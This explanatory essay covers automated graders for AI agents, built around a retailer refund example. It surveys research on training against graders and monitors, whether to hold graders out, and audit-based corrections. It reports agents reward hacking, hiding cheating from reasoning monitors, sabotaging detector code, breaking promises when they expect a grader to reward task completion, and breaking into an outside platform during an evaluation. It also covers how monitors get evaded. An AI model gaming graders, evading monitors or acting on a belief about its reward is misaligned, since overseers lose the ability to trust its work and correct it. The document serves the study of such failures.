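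A system could also vary the limit on attempts by task. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows that after k attempts, one more adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of success, where p is the chance that each attempt succeeds. A fourth attempt therefore helps most on tasks that the agent gets right a quarter of the time, and doesn't help on tasks it never gets right. Yet at least 13 of the 221 papers Bae surveyed give the hardest tasks the most attempts. In Bae's experiments, moving attempts to more promising tasks still helped when the grader rejected 20% of correct work, but the benefit almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong work, so this approach needs a grader that rarely accepts wrong work.

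Another option is to use a second grader for the final check. The first grader guides the retries, and the second grades only the version that passed. The system releases the work only if the second grader also passes it, and the agent never receives that grader's comments. With three attempts, the retailer's first grader passes 39 wrong refunds. A second grader with the same error rates would pass about 4 of them if its errors were independent of the first grader's, or about 22 if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. It would also block between 44 and 88 correct refunds, which employees would then have to review.

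This works only if the second verdict ends the process. If the system sends rejected work back for more attempts, the retries become a search for the second grader's mistakes too. For code patches, Wu and colleagues similarly separate tests that influenced the search from evidence kept for the final assessment. They add that even a hidden test may not be fully independent if the same model wrote it.

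Developers can also give the agent less feedback, such as a bare "fail" or the name of the failed criterion. This makes it harder for the agent to tailor a wrong answer to the grader, but it also makes honest mistakes harder to fix. The results from ImpossibleBench don't show how much feedback is best, because they combine the effect of feedback with that of extra attempts. A retailer could give the agent full comments on mistakes that code can confirm, such as a wrong order number, and say less about matters of judgement.

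Finally, the system can let the agent give up. ImpossibleBench told agents to request human help if they found an error in the task, and the request ended the run. On the contradictory tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the ordinary tasks fell only slightly. These are 2025 models, so a developer should test the option on the current agent. Somebody also has to answer the requests, and if a benchmark scores giving up the same as a wrong answer, an agent that asks for help will look no better than one that guesses.

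## What happens when the agent is trained against the grader that guards it

Retries and best-of-n selection can find the grader's mistakes case by case, but they don't change the agent. Training on the grader's verdicts does change it, making the agent more likely to repeat mistakes that the grader accepted. A false accept rate measured before training is therefore based on errors that the agent may no longer make.

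### Which mistakes training removes

Suppose the retailer trains its agent with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method, and uses its gate's verdicts as the reward. One round has four steps:

1. The agent makes several attempts, say eight, at the same refund request.
2. The grader gives each attempt 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
3. The algorithm works out each attempt's advantage, which is (score − group average) / group standard deviation.
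4. It adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose that of eight attempts, two are correct and pass, five are wrong and fail, and one is wrong but passes because the grader accepts a customer's false story as true. Each pass gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failure gets −0.77. Training makes the five caught errors rarer, but it encourages the missed error as much as each correct answer, because the advantage depends only on the score.

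The effect is stronger on a request that the agent can't do. If all eight attempts are wrong and the grader accepts one, that attempt's advantage is +2.65, about twice as large. If the grader rejects all eight, the scores are equal and the agent learns nothing. So the agent can only learn from such a request how to get a wrong answer accepted.

Over many rounds of training, a type of answer becomes more common if it passes more often than the agent's average answer to the same request. Correct answers usually come to predominate when the agent can produce them. The retailer's grader passes 90% of correct refunds, so in the long run an error has to pass more than 90% of the time to displace them. If the grader passed only half of correct refunds, at random, an error that passed more than half the time could displace them. So besides annoying customers, a high false reject rate makes training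 riskier.

Training can also spread habits that nobody meant to reward. Suppose 60% of the agent's replies end confidently and pass 80% of the time, while the other 40% pass 65% of the time. If the next version of the agent reproduces the mix of replies that passed, the share of confident endings changes by

covariance of the habit and passing / average pass rate = 0.036 / 0.74

That is a rise of about 5 percentage points, to 65%. After ten such rounds at the same pass rates, the share would be 92%. This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a small artificial policy trained with GRPO. Traits positively correlated with reward became more common, negatively correlated traits became rarer, and the equation closely matched both changes.

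A retailer can train against its gate without intending to. Many developers fine-tune an agent on past successes, and if "success" means that the case passed the gate, the gate determines the training data. In the earlier example, 100 of the 200 wrong refunds contain arithmetic errors and 100 rest on customers' false stories. The cases that passed would include 720 correct refunds, 1 arithmetic error and 19 false stories. An agent that reproduced this mix would make far fewer mistakes, but nearly all of them would be the kind the grader misses most often, so the false accept rate would rise from 10% to about 18%.

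Customers would still benefit in that case, since only about 0.6% of released refunds would be wrong, down from 2.7%. A rising false accept rate is harmless if training has only removed errors the grader was already catching, but harmful if the agent has also learned new errors that pass the grader.

### The refund figures after training

Suppose training cuts the agent's wrong outputs from 200 to 100, but the grader now passes 90 of those 100 and still blocks 10% of correct work.

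| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs in 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Wrong refunds released | 20 | 90 |
| False accept rate | 10% | 90% |
| Correct refunds released | 720 | 810 |
| Requests passed | 740 | 900 |
| Wrong among the released | 2.7% | 10% |

Before training, the grader caught 180 errors and missed 20. This result could have come about if the agent learned to handle 100 of the 180 requests correctly, learned wrong answers that pass the grader on 70, and kept making errors that the grader catches on the other 10. With the 20 errors that the grader already missed, 90 wrong refunds now go out. The agent makes half as many errors as before, but the work that gets released is nearly four times as likely to be wrong.

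At the prices used earlier ($100 for a wrong payment and $2 for an employee's check of a blocked request), the total cost rises from $2,520 to $9,200. The amount the gate saves the retailer, compared with releasing everything, falls from $17,480 to $800.

The usual reports would hide this. The pass rate has risen from 74% to 90%, which looks like progress. If the retailer corrects the pass rate using the old error rates, the estimated share of correct work is

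(0.90 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 1

The corrected estimate of the agent's error rate is zero, although the agent gets one request in ten wrong. An audit would reveal this quickly. Employees who check 300 randomly chosen refunds that passed should find about 30 wrong ones, compared with about 8 before training.

Training can be worthwhile even if it makes the grader less reliable as a gate. If training halved the agent's errors, released work would be more accurate than before as long as the grader's false accept rate stayed below about 22%. In a real system, training might push the rate above that point.

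### Optimizing a reward model too far

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 study of over-optimization also covered reinforcement learning. They trained language models on the scores of the same proxy reward models that they had used for best-of-n, then measured true quality with the larger "gold" model that stood in for people. With d again as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and original models, the gain in gold score followed

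gain = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. True quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(a/b). Whatever the constants, the formula implies that the gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The proxy's score keeps rising between those two points.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty raised proxy scores at a given divergence but produced no measurable improvement in gold scores, so it worked much like stopping the training earlier. This result may depend on the training settings. Because the models are old, the shape of the curve is more useful today than its exact numbers.

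Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, built a deliberately poor grader to see how far training could go wrong. It awarded points for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length, regardless of whether the answer was right. They used it to train the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, then tested the model on 320 others. Accuracy fell from 50.0%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%.

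A diagnostic score tracked during training measured how much a response looked like a lawyer's work. It was not part of the reward, but it rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, and to about 0.99 on a smaller test set. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward also favoured. Once nearly every response scored close to the maximum, the diagnostic could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. A monitor can therefore fail without being part of the reward if it relies on the same features as the reward.

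Most of the lost accuracy came from missing answers. The model gave a properly formatted answer to 90.0% of the questions before training and 10.9% afterwards. Of the roughly 35 answers it still gave, 65.7% were right. The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, and the reward favoured responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed, so many responses may have hit the limit before reaching it. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether this caused the missing answers or the model learned to avoid committing to an answer.

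A small reward for correctness would not have fixed the problem. In the reported figures, a bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 for style, while the trained model's typical output scored about 1.0. The reward for correctness would have to exceed about two points for a short, correct response to outscore a long, evasive one. A developer who combines several criteria into one reward faces the same trade-off. Multiplying pass-or-fail checks, as τ-bench does, prevents good style from making up for a wrong answer.

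The study used one model and one random seed, and no retailer would knowingly choose such a grader. It is better evidence of how training can exploit a bad grader than of what happens with an ordinary one.

### Penalizing what a monitor detects

When an agent games its grader, a developer may be tempted to add a monitor and penalize whatever it flags. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) while training a reasoning model on coding tasks. The model had learned to pass some tests without doing the work. A GPT-4o monitor caught 95% of this cheating when it could read the model's written reasoning and 60% when it saw only the model's actions.

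They then added the monitor's verdict to the reward. With a little training, the agent became more capable and cheated less. With more training, it still cheated at a substantial rate but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning, and the monitor missed most of the cheating. The refund table shows the same pattern, with fewer errors in total but a much smaller share of them caught.

Learning to cheat on one grader may also affect an agent's behaviour elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious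 users.

In one test, the team asked the model to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, and the model tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The resulting detectors were only 65% as effective as those from a baseline model. Many developers now have agents write or run checks on other agents' work, so a model that has learned to cheat could weaken the next grader as well as fool the current one.

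The team made cheating more likely by supplying the information and choosing vulnerable environments, so ordinary training should produce less of it. They also found that describing cheating as acceptable in that setting, in the training instructions, was a partial remedy. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This would do little for the retailer's gate, because the agent would still send it wrong work that passes.

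### Agents that act on beliefs about their grader

An agent can exploit a grader's blind spot out of habit, without knowing that the grader exists. An agent that works out what its grader rewards is harder to guard against, because it can adjust when the grader changes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, and its definition of a grader includes a monitor in deployment.

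The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones, and another's claimed the reverse. If the model's style changed to match the grader's supposed preference, it was putting that preference above users'.

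Later versions sided more with the grader, on average across 14 coding tests. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leaders instead, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

The team also tested a higher-stakes choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

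| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents claimed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke the promise when they claimed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the earlier one when the documents claimed that honesty earned reward, and much less honest when they claimed otherwise. A company that tested it only under a grader known to check honesty could easily conclude it was trustworthy. The retailer could make a similar mistake if it tested its agent with the gate running and then, to save money, stopped grading small refunds.

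Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tests without supervising how they passed, and both learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model's choices shifted towards the grader's supposed preference. On one style choice, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5 shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

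In these experiments, the evidence that reward-seeking increased during training comes from a single run, most tasks were short, and training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues caution that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work well. Olmo 3 may also have had less reinforcement learning than o3, or a different kind. Together, the two results suggest that such training can produce reward-seeking but doesn't always do so.

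Signs of the same behaviour have appeared outside these experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them. Højmark and colleagues also cite METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The retailer therefore has reason to keep its grader's code, rubric and logs where the agent can't read them.

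Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal how much the agent considers its grader. On the reward-seeking tests, two of the o3 versions mentioned the grader in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of runs, but chose final actions to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading.

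Researchers are starting to study when training produces this behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare at the start, as long as training is varied enough.

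If that is right, a narrow agent trained on one refund gate would mostly learn that gate's quirks, while a general model trained on thousands of graders would be more likely to learn to look for the grader. A retailer that buys a general model would get that tendency even if the retailer never trained the agent against its own gate.

### When training on a grader improves the work

Training on a grader often improves an agent, which is why developers do it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality rose at first and then fell, and Baker and colleagues' agent improved when it was trained lightly against the monitor.

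Accurate checks can withstand far more training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on mathematics and coding problems, grading its answers with simple rules such as comparing the final answer with the known one. The model's accuracy on problems from a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models here because it expected the model to exploit them. A wrong number hardly ever matches the known answer, so training has few false accepts to reinforce.

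That success is weaker evidence for the retailer, because DeepSeek's checks had the correct answers, which a deployed gate usually lacks. But the retailer could train the agent on past cases that employees have settled. Code that compares the agent's refund with the settled amount should be a much safer source of reward than a judge that reads the conversation.

Training can also improve behaviour that no simple rule can check. OpenAI reported that rewarding a model in realistic situations for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction improved its results on many alignment tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models and its own training data. GPT-OSS-20B improved on subjects that the training had not covered and on separate alignment tests, and it resisted prompts that tried to give it a harmful persona. The results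 on other models were much weaker, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve. They don't report the graders' false accept rates before and after training.

The 90% false accept rate in the refund example is also higher than the available figures for coding agents. The original SWE-bench Verified tests passed about 36% of leading agents' wrong attempts, by the earlier estimate based on SWE-ABS. Developers had probably trained many of the underlying models on similar tests, though not necessarily these ones. Even 36% would be too high for the retailer, because if training halved the agent's errors to 100, about 4.3% of released refunds would be wrong, compared with 2.7% before training.

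## The case for keeping the deployed grader out of training, and the case against

If training on the gate's verdicts can teach an agent to get past the gate, the obvious remedy is to train the agent with a different grader. The gate is then a held-out grader, meaning developers never use its verdicts to train the agent it judges. The retailer would run two graders, one to supply rewards during training and one to screen payments.

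AI safety researchers have argued about a larger version of this question, which is whether developers should train on the results of a test for misaligned models or save the test for the end. Misaligned models are models with aims their developers didn't intend.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training a model, and 10% of them would produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, it passes 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, getting one that passes takes between five and six training runs on average.

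Now suppose the developer penalizes models during training for failing the test, and a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass. Training will probably make that change rather than the much larger one of giving the model different aims. Nearly every model then passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned drops back to 10%.

The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a guess about how training works. That guess would be too low if good behaviour were easier to learn than a way around the test.

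The 50% also assumes that each idea has an independent 10% chance of working, but ideas from the same research field may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that they all work and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first try is then 50% likely to be aligned, but one that passes after one failure is only 10% likely to be, and after two failures about 1%, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. Discarding failures also helps less when the test is weak. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, it raises the chance of alignment to just 2%.

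The same arithmetic applies to single outputs. The retailer's original agent gets 80% of refunds right, rising to 97.3% among those the gate passes. In the earlier example of training against the gate, 90% of refunds were correct both before and after grading, so passing the gate did not make a refund more likely to be correct. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, warns that training changes the cases a grader later receives. A correction to the grader's calibration therefore no longer holds after the next round of training.

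Refunds are an easier problem than whole models in some ways. A wrong refund costs $100, while a misaligned model could do damage in every task it receives. The retailer can also audit refunds, whereas nobody can look up whether a model is aligned. But one agent's refund decisions are far from independent. If the agent and the gate misread the same policy clause, every case that depends on that clause can pass. A revise loop also differs from discarding a model and starting again, because the grader's comments guide the next attempt.

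### Training and deployment need different graders

OpenAI's work on code review offers a more practical argument for keeping the deployed grader out of training. As described earlier, Trębacz and colleagues accept false alarms from the checks they train on but want few from the reviewer that programmers use. Training checks can also use extra details of the task to enforce instructions precisely, while the deployed reviewer has to infer the programmer's intent from incomplete specifications. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single grader for both settings could fail in both, partly because a model trained too hard to score well on it may write overly cautious or stylised code.

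For the retailer, the difference in the information available to the two graders matters more than the difference in their error rates. A training grader can compare refunds with amounts employees have settled, but the gate has no such amount for a new case. The two graders would therefore be different programs even if nobody worried about gaming.

The argument about false alarms is weaker here. A gate with no human review after it has to catch errors, just as a training check does, and a training check that rejects too much correct work makes training riskier.

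This is also an argument for two designs, which are not necessarily independent graders. A developer could use the same model with a strict cut-off in training and a looser cut-off in deployment, and the agent could still learn what that model misses. OpenAI's code generator and reviewer are the same underlying model. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks, but they have no clean way to measure this. They instead compare how often the reviewer finds useful issues in Codex's code and in human code, and report that it remains similarly effective by that measure.

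### Finding out that training went wrong

A held-out grader can also show that training has gone wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the training record alone can't show this, even when it includes every prompt, answer and verdict, as well as the model's parameters and gradients.

The proof compares a case where every answer the grader accepted is correct with one where some are wrong. The training algorithm receives only the grader's verdicts, so it produces the same records in both cases. Any alarm based on those records alone will therefore go off equally often whether or not there are errors. The proof does not rule out that a person who knows the subject could find the errors by reading the answers, since that knowledge comes from outside the records.

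In one experiment, a small language model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and earlier ones were wrong. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. A second grader could have exposed this if it had checked the earlier digits.

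Other experiments support using held-out graders for diagnosis. Zhou and Tao (2026) found in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that low scores on a monitor used in training didn't show whether a model had stopped cheating, while held-out tests did. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a separate panel of graders to find improvements that the training grader had wrongly credited.

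Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, during a training run, Anthropic noticed its model Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the training tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

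Developers diagnose an agent's failures so that they can fix them, but acting on a diagnosis lets the grader influence the next agent. The influence is strongest when the developer adds the grader's score to the reward. It is weaker when the developer uses the score to choose between finished training runs, and weaker still when somebody investigates the cause of a failure and repairs the training tasks. A developer who never acts on the grader's results keeps it entirely separate from training, but gets no benefit from the diagnosis.

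Separation can also fail by accident. Anthropic tries hard to keep a model's written reasoning out of the reward, because it fears that training on the reasoning teaches the model to hide it. But it found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the reasoning.

### Training may help the agent more than it harms the gate

Opponents of strict separation point out that every training objective already overlaps with what the deployed grader checks. An agent that learns from settled refunds also learns to pass the grader, because the grader passes most correct refunds. An agent that learns from people's preferences may pick up a tone that model graders score highly. Keeping the deployed grader out of training reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it.

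They add that a developer should care about the net effect of training, because training can improve released work even while it weakens the gate. For example, if training cut the agent's errors from 200 to 20 in 1,000, 98% of released work would be correct even if the gate passed everything, compared with the original 97.3%.

The calculation about whole models rests on the assumption that training against the test would leave the share of aligned models at 10%. If training also made alignment more likely, it could be the better choice even though it ruins the test. But the retailer couldn't use the gate's own verdicts to confirm that errors had fallen to 20, for the reason Moya and colleagues prove. It would need an audit or another grader. So training on one grader can be justified, but only with another source of evidence.

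Researchers who favour some training on monitors also note that developers already train models on imperfect judgements of their replies, and the resulting models are mostly helpful and honest in ordinary use. If several graders have different blind spots, learning to fool all of them may be harder than learning to give good answers. Critics reply that developers who train on every grader they have can't tell whether the model has learned to fool them all. Even supporters accept that keeping some graders out of training may be very important.

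*Should you train against the monitor?*, an informal post, suggests that the choice depends on how much of a system's safety comes from the model's own alignment and how much from monitoring. If monitoring adds nothing, there is no reason to protect the monitor. Its author gives only about a 35% chance that a developer deploying a single model should train against the monitor, but expects the case for doing so to strengthen as safety depends more on alignment. A retailer whose agent made one error in 1,000 refunds would similarly have less to lose by training on its gate.

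Keeping the grader out of training also wastes a useful signal. The gate produces a verdict on every case at almost no extra cost, while an employee's check costs $2. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, both to reward the model in training and to select among up to 256 candidates at run time. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search. Even though the probes had been used in training, success rates still rose as they selected from more candidates. However, selection needs only a good ranking, so these results may not carry over to a gate.

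### A ratio for deciding

A simple ratio can help with the decision. It was designed for scheming models, which pretend to be aligned while pursuing other aims. Before training against a monitor, a model might turn out to be one of three things:

- aligned, with probability A
- a schemer that the monitor catches, with probability W
- a schemer that the monitor misses, with probability S

Assume that training eliminates the schemers that the monitor catches. The ratio compares the balance between the two remaining types before and after training:

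R = (A / S after training) / (A / S before training)

If R is 1, training favours neither type. With A = 30%, W = 60% and S = 10%, the chance of an aligned model then rises to 75%, but the chance of an undetected schemer also rises, to 25%. To keep the latter from rising, training has to satisfy

R ≥ 1 + W / A

In this example, training must favour aligned models over undetected schemers by a factor of at least three (R ≥ 3). This threshold rises as the monitor catches schemers more often, because training then has more probability to redistribute. A developer who mainly fears an undetected schemer shouldn't train on the monitor without good evidence that R is that high.

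For the retailer, A corresponds to its 800 correct refunds, W to the 180 errors that the gate catches, and S to the 20 it misses. The threshold is 1 + 180/800, or 1.225, which is much easier to reach. The table uses the earlier prices and the assumption that the gate still blocks 10% of correct work.

| Scenario | R | Correct refunds | Errors caught | Errors missed | Wrong among the released | Cost |
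|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the gate | – | 800 | 180 | 20 | 2.7% | $2,520 |
| Training favours neither type | 1 | 975.6 | 0 | 24.4 | 2.7% | $2,634 |
| Training just reaches the threshold | 1.225 | 980 | 0 | 20 | 2.2% | $2,196 |
| The earlier example of training gone wrong | 0.25 | 900 | 10 | 90 | 10% | $9,200 |

The second row shows why people can disagree about the same result. Training has removed almost 90% of the agent's errors, but the retailer loses slightly more money because the few extra errors that get through cost more than it saves on checks. The third row shows a weakness in the case for separation. Training might have prevented the 180 errors that the gate catches, so that count may overstate the gate's value.

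Estimating R is the hard part. For scheming models, nobody can count the schemers that the monitor misses. Developers could train on some monitors and test with others, but the result might not hold for failures that none of the monitors detect. The retailer can estimate R by auditing refunds that passed, before and after training. Auditing 300 refunds each time would easily reveal an R of 0.25, but distinguishing an R of 1 from 1.225 would take thousands of audits.

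### Reserving some graders

A developer can train on some graders and reserve others for deployment, but the most accurate grader is the most useful in both roles. The retailer can partly avoid this choice because its most accurate grader, the comparison with settled amounts, can't work as a gate. It can train on that comparison, use a separate judge to check payments, and have employees audit a sample of the payments the judge approves.

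If the retailer later improves the gate, it should avoid tuning the gate and the training rewards on the same mistakes, because both may then end up with the same gaps. It also has to keep the gate's verdicts out of any set of "successful" cases it uses for fine-tuning.

### Repairing the training data

Developers can look for the cause of what a grader detects and change the tasks, instead of penalizing the behavior. Anthropic did this after discarding part of the Mythos Preview run. In April 2026, it also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use as having faults such as exploitable rewards, and reinstated them only after they were repaired. The grader's findings still influence training, but the agent gets no direct reward for avoiding detection. The method depends on people taking the findings seriously, and Anthropic admits that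 its reviewers sometimes dismissed flags on tasks that were flawed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar process, in which the company paused internal access to a model for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests hadn't covered. OpenAI then built new tests from the failures and worked on the model's alignment before restoring limited access. It reports that improving the model's results on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. It also added monitoring and gave users more control, so the new tests account for only part of the system's overall improvement.

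The retailer could have employees decide the amounts of refunds that the gate blocked, then train the agent on those amounts. But this would teach the agent nothing about errors that the gate misses. The retailer can find those errors only by auditing refunds that the gate passed or from customers' complaints.

Training can also help repair the grader. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes training an agent against the benchmark's grader. The agent learned to exploit a weakness in the grader, which was then fixed. A retailer could train a copy of its agent against the gate, use the exploits it finds to improve the gate, and then discard the copy.

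### Adding audits to the reward

Moya and colleagues tested a way to train on a flawed grader and correct it with audits. Let g be the direction in which training would normally change the model to raise the grader's acceptance rate, and let p_H be the probability of a wrong answer that the grader accepts. Their method changes the model in the direction

g − λ × (the part of the gradient of p_H at right angles to g)

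The gradient of p_H is the direction that increases accepted errors fastest, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Because the correction is at right angles to g, it doesn't slow the rise in acceptance at that moment. Every accepted answer is either correct or an error, so any reduction in accepted errors from the correction comes with an equal gain in accepted correct answers.

On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2%. For the retailer, checking a quarter of 740 passed refunds would cost $370, far less than a few wrong payments. But the digit task had one simple loophole, whereas customers' false stories vary much more, so a small sample may not represent them as well. The method also assumes that the grader accepts every correct answer, but the retailer's gate rejects some.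 The retailer would need new audits to measure the result, since the agent would have learned from the old ones.

### Using the grader gently in training

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested whether developers can limit the damage when they do train on a monitor. Qwen3-4B, a small model, could cheat on coding problems by overwriting the function that ran the tests. The team either penalized the model in proportion to the monitor's score, gave it a fixed penalty when the score exceeded a cut-off, or dropped the flagged attempts from training.

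Stronger penalties suppressed cheating more often but were more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor. With the heaviest proportional penalty, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers in 40% of runs. When the monitor was a probe, dropping flagged attempts stopped the model from learning to evade it by changing its internal activity, but the model still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. When the monitor was a model judge, dropping flagged attempts had no benefit.

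A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would work. Artificial monitors that made random mistakes and were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average reward of 0.8, and an honest attempt earned about 1.25. The model couldn't learn to exploit mistakes that followed no pattern. A retailer choosing a grader for training should therefore consider how predictable its mistakes are as well as how many it makes.

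Easier problems also cut the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating from 100% to 60%. In a separate biography-writing task, a more capable judge with a lower cut-off for flagging was critical to stopping the model from padding its answers with invented facts. Still, no method in the study fully prevented cheating without reducing performance. The study used one small model and loopholes the team already knew about.

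*Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* proposes labelling each training example to tell the model how it will be graded. In deployment, developers change the label to describe a better grader than they could use in training. In simple experiments, this reduced political bias and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The retailer could label some training cases "checked by an automatic judge" and others "checked by an employee", then use the second label for every live case. This might steer an agent that adjusts its behaviour to its grader, as the late version of o3 did. But the label would be false for most live cases, and an agent that worked this out could go back to satisfying the automatic judge.

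## Whether a held-out grader stays reliable

Keeping the gate's verdicts out of the reward removes the most direct way training can weaken the gate, but other ways remain. The agent may still learn from a similar grader, developers may choose between versions of the agent by their pass rates, and verdicts on live cases may end up in later training data. Researchers call it spillover when training against one grader makes a different, held-out grader less reliable.

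### How training still reaches the gate

An agent that learns to satisfy one grader may satisfy a similar one for the same wrong reasons. Developers often guard against this by using a held-out grader from another model family. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) does this and also hides the training rubric from the held-out judge. It argues that a rise in the judge's scores therefore reflects quality that a model gaming its reward "could not manufacture". This claim is too strong because models from different companies share many errors. However, the paper also reports gains on three measures that don't involve a judge.

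A shared rubric can cause the same problem as a shared model. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that strong graders preferred the trained model to the original when they used the training rubric, but preferred the original when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. If the retailer's gate used the same rubric as its training judge, it would probably have approved the change.

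The second route is best-of-n selection with whole agents as the candidates. Suppose the retailer trains two versions of its agent without using the gate, then deploys whichever passes the gate more often. Version A gets 850 of 1,000 refunds right, and the gate misses 15 of its 150 errors. Version B gets 800 right, and the gate misses 80 of its 200 errors. If the gate blocks 10% of correct work, A passes 780 times and B passes 800 times, so the retailer picks B. About 10% of B's released refunds are wrong, compared with 1.9% of A's.

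Something similar may happen with safety tests. *nostalgebraist's shortform* discusses a system card (a developer's report on a new model) that describes running the same tests on many snapshots during training and using the results to guide the training. nostalgebraist infers that the developer keeps training until enough tests pass and then releases that snapshot. A pass is weaker evidence of safety under this rule, because the developer would have kept training if the snapshot had failed.

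Selection of this kind is easy to overlook in published work. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) audited the source code of programs that detect intruders from computer logs. Four of them, Orthrus, Velox, ThreaTrace and MAGIC, used the test labels to make selections, and two of these four used test results to choose which saved version of the model to report.

The third route is the one described earlier, in which developers fine-tune the agent on live cases that passed the gate. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that this is a form of training on a reward, because fine-tuning on a filtered set maximizes the average of

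reward × log(probability of the output)

where the reward is 1 for work the filter accepted and 0 for the rest. *OffSeeker* (2026) built 33,000 training examples for a research agent this way, with a model judge as one of several filters. Those runs came from a purpose-built system, not from live customers.

### Separation that fails by accident

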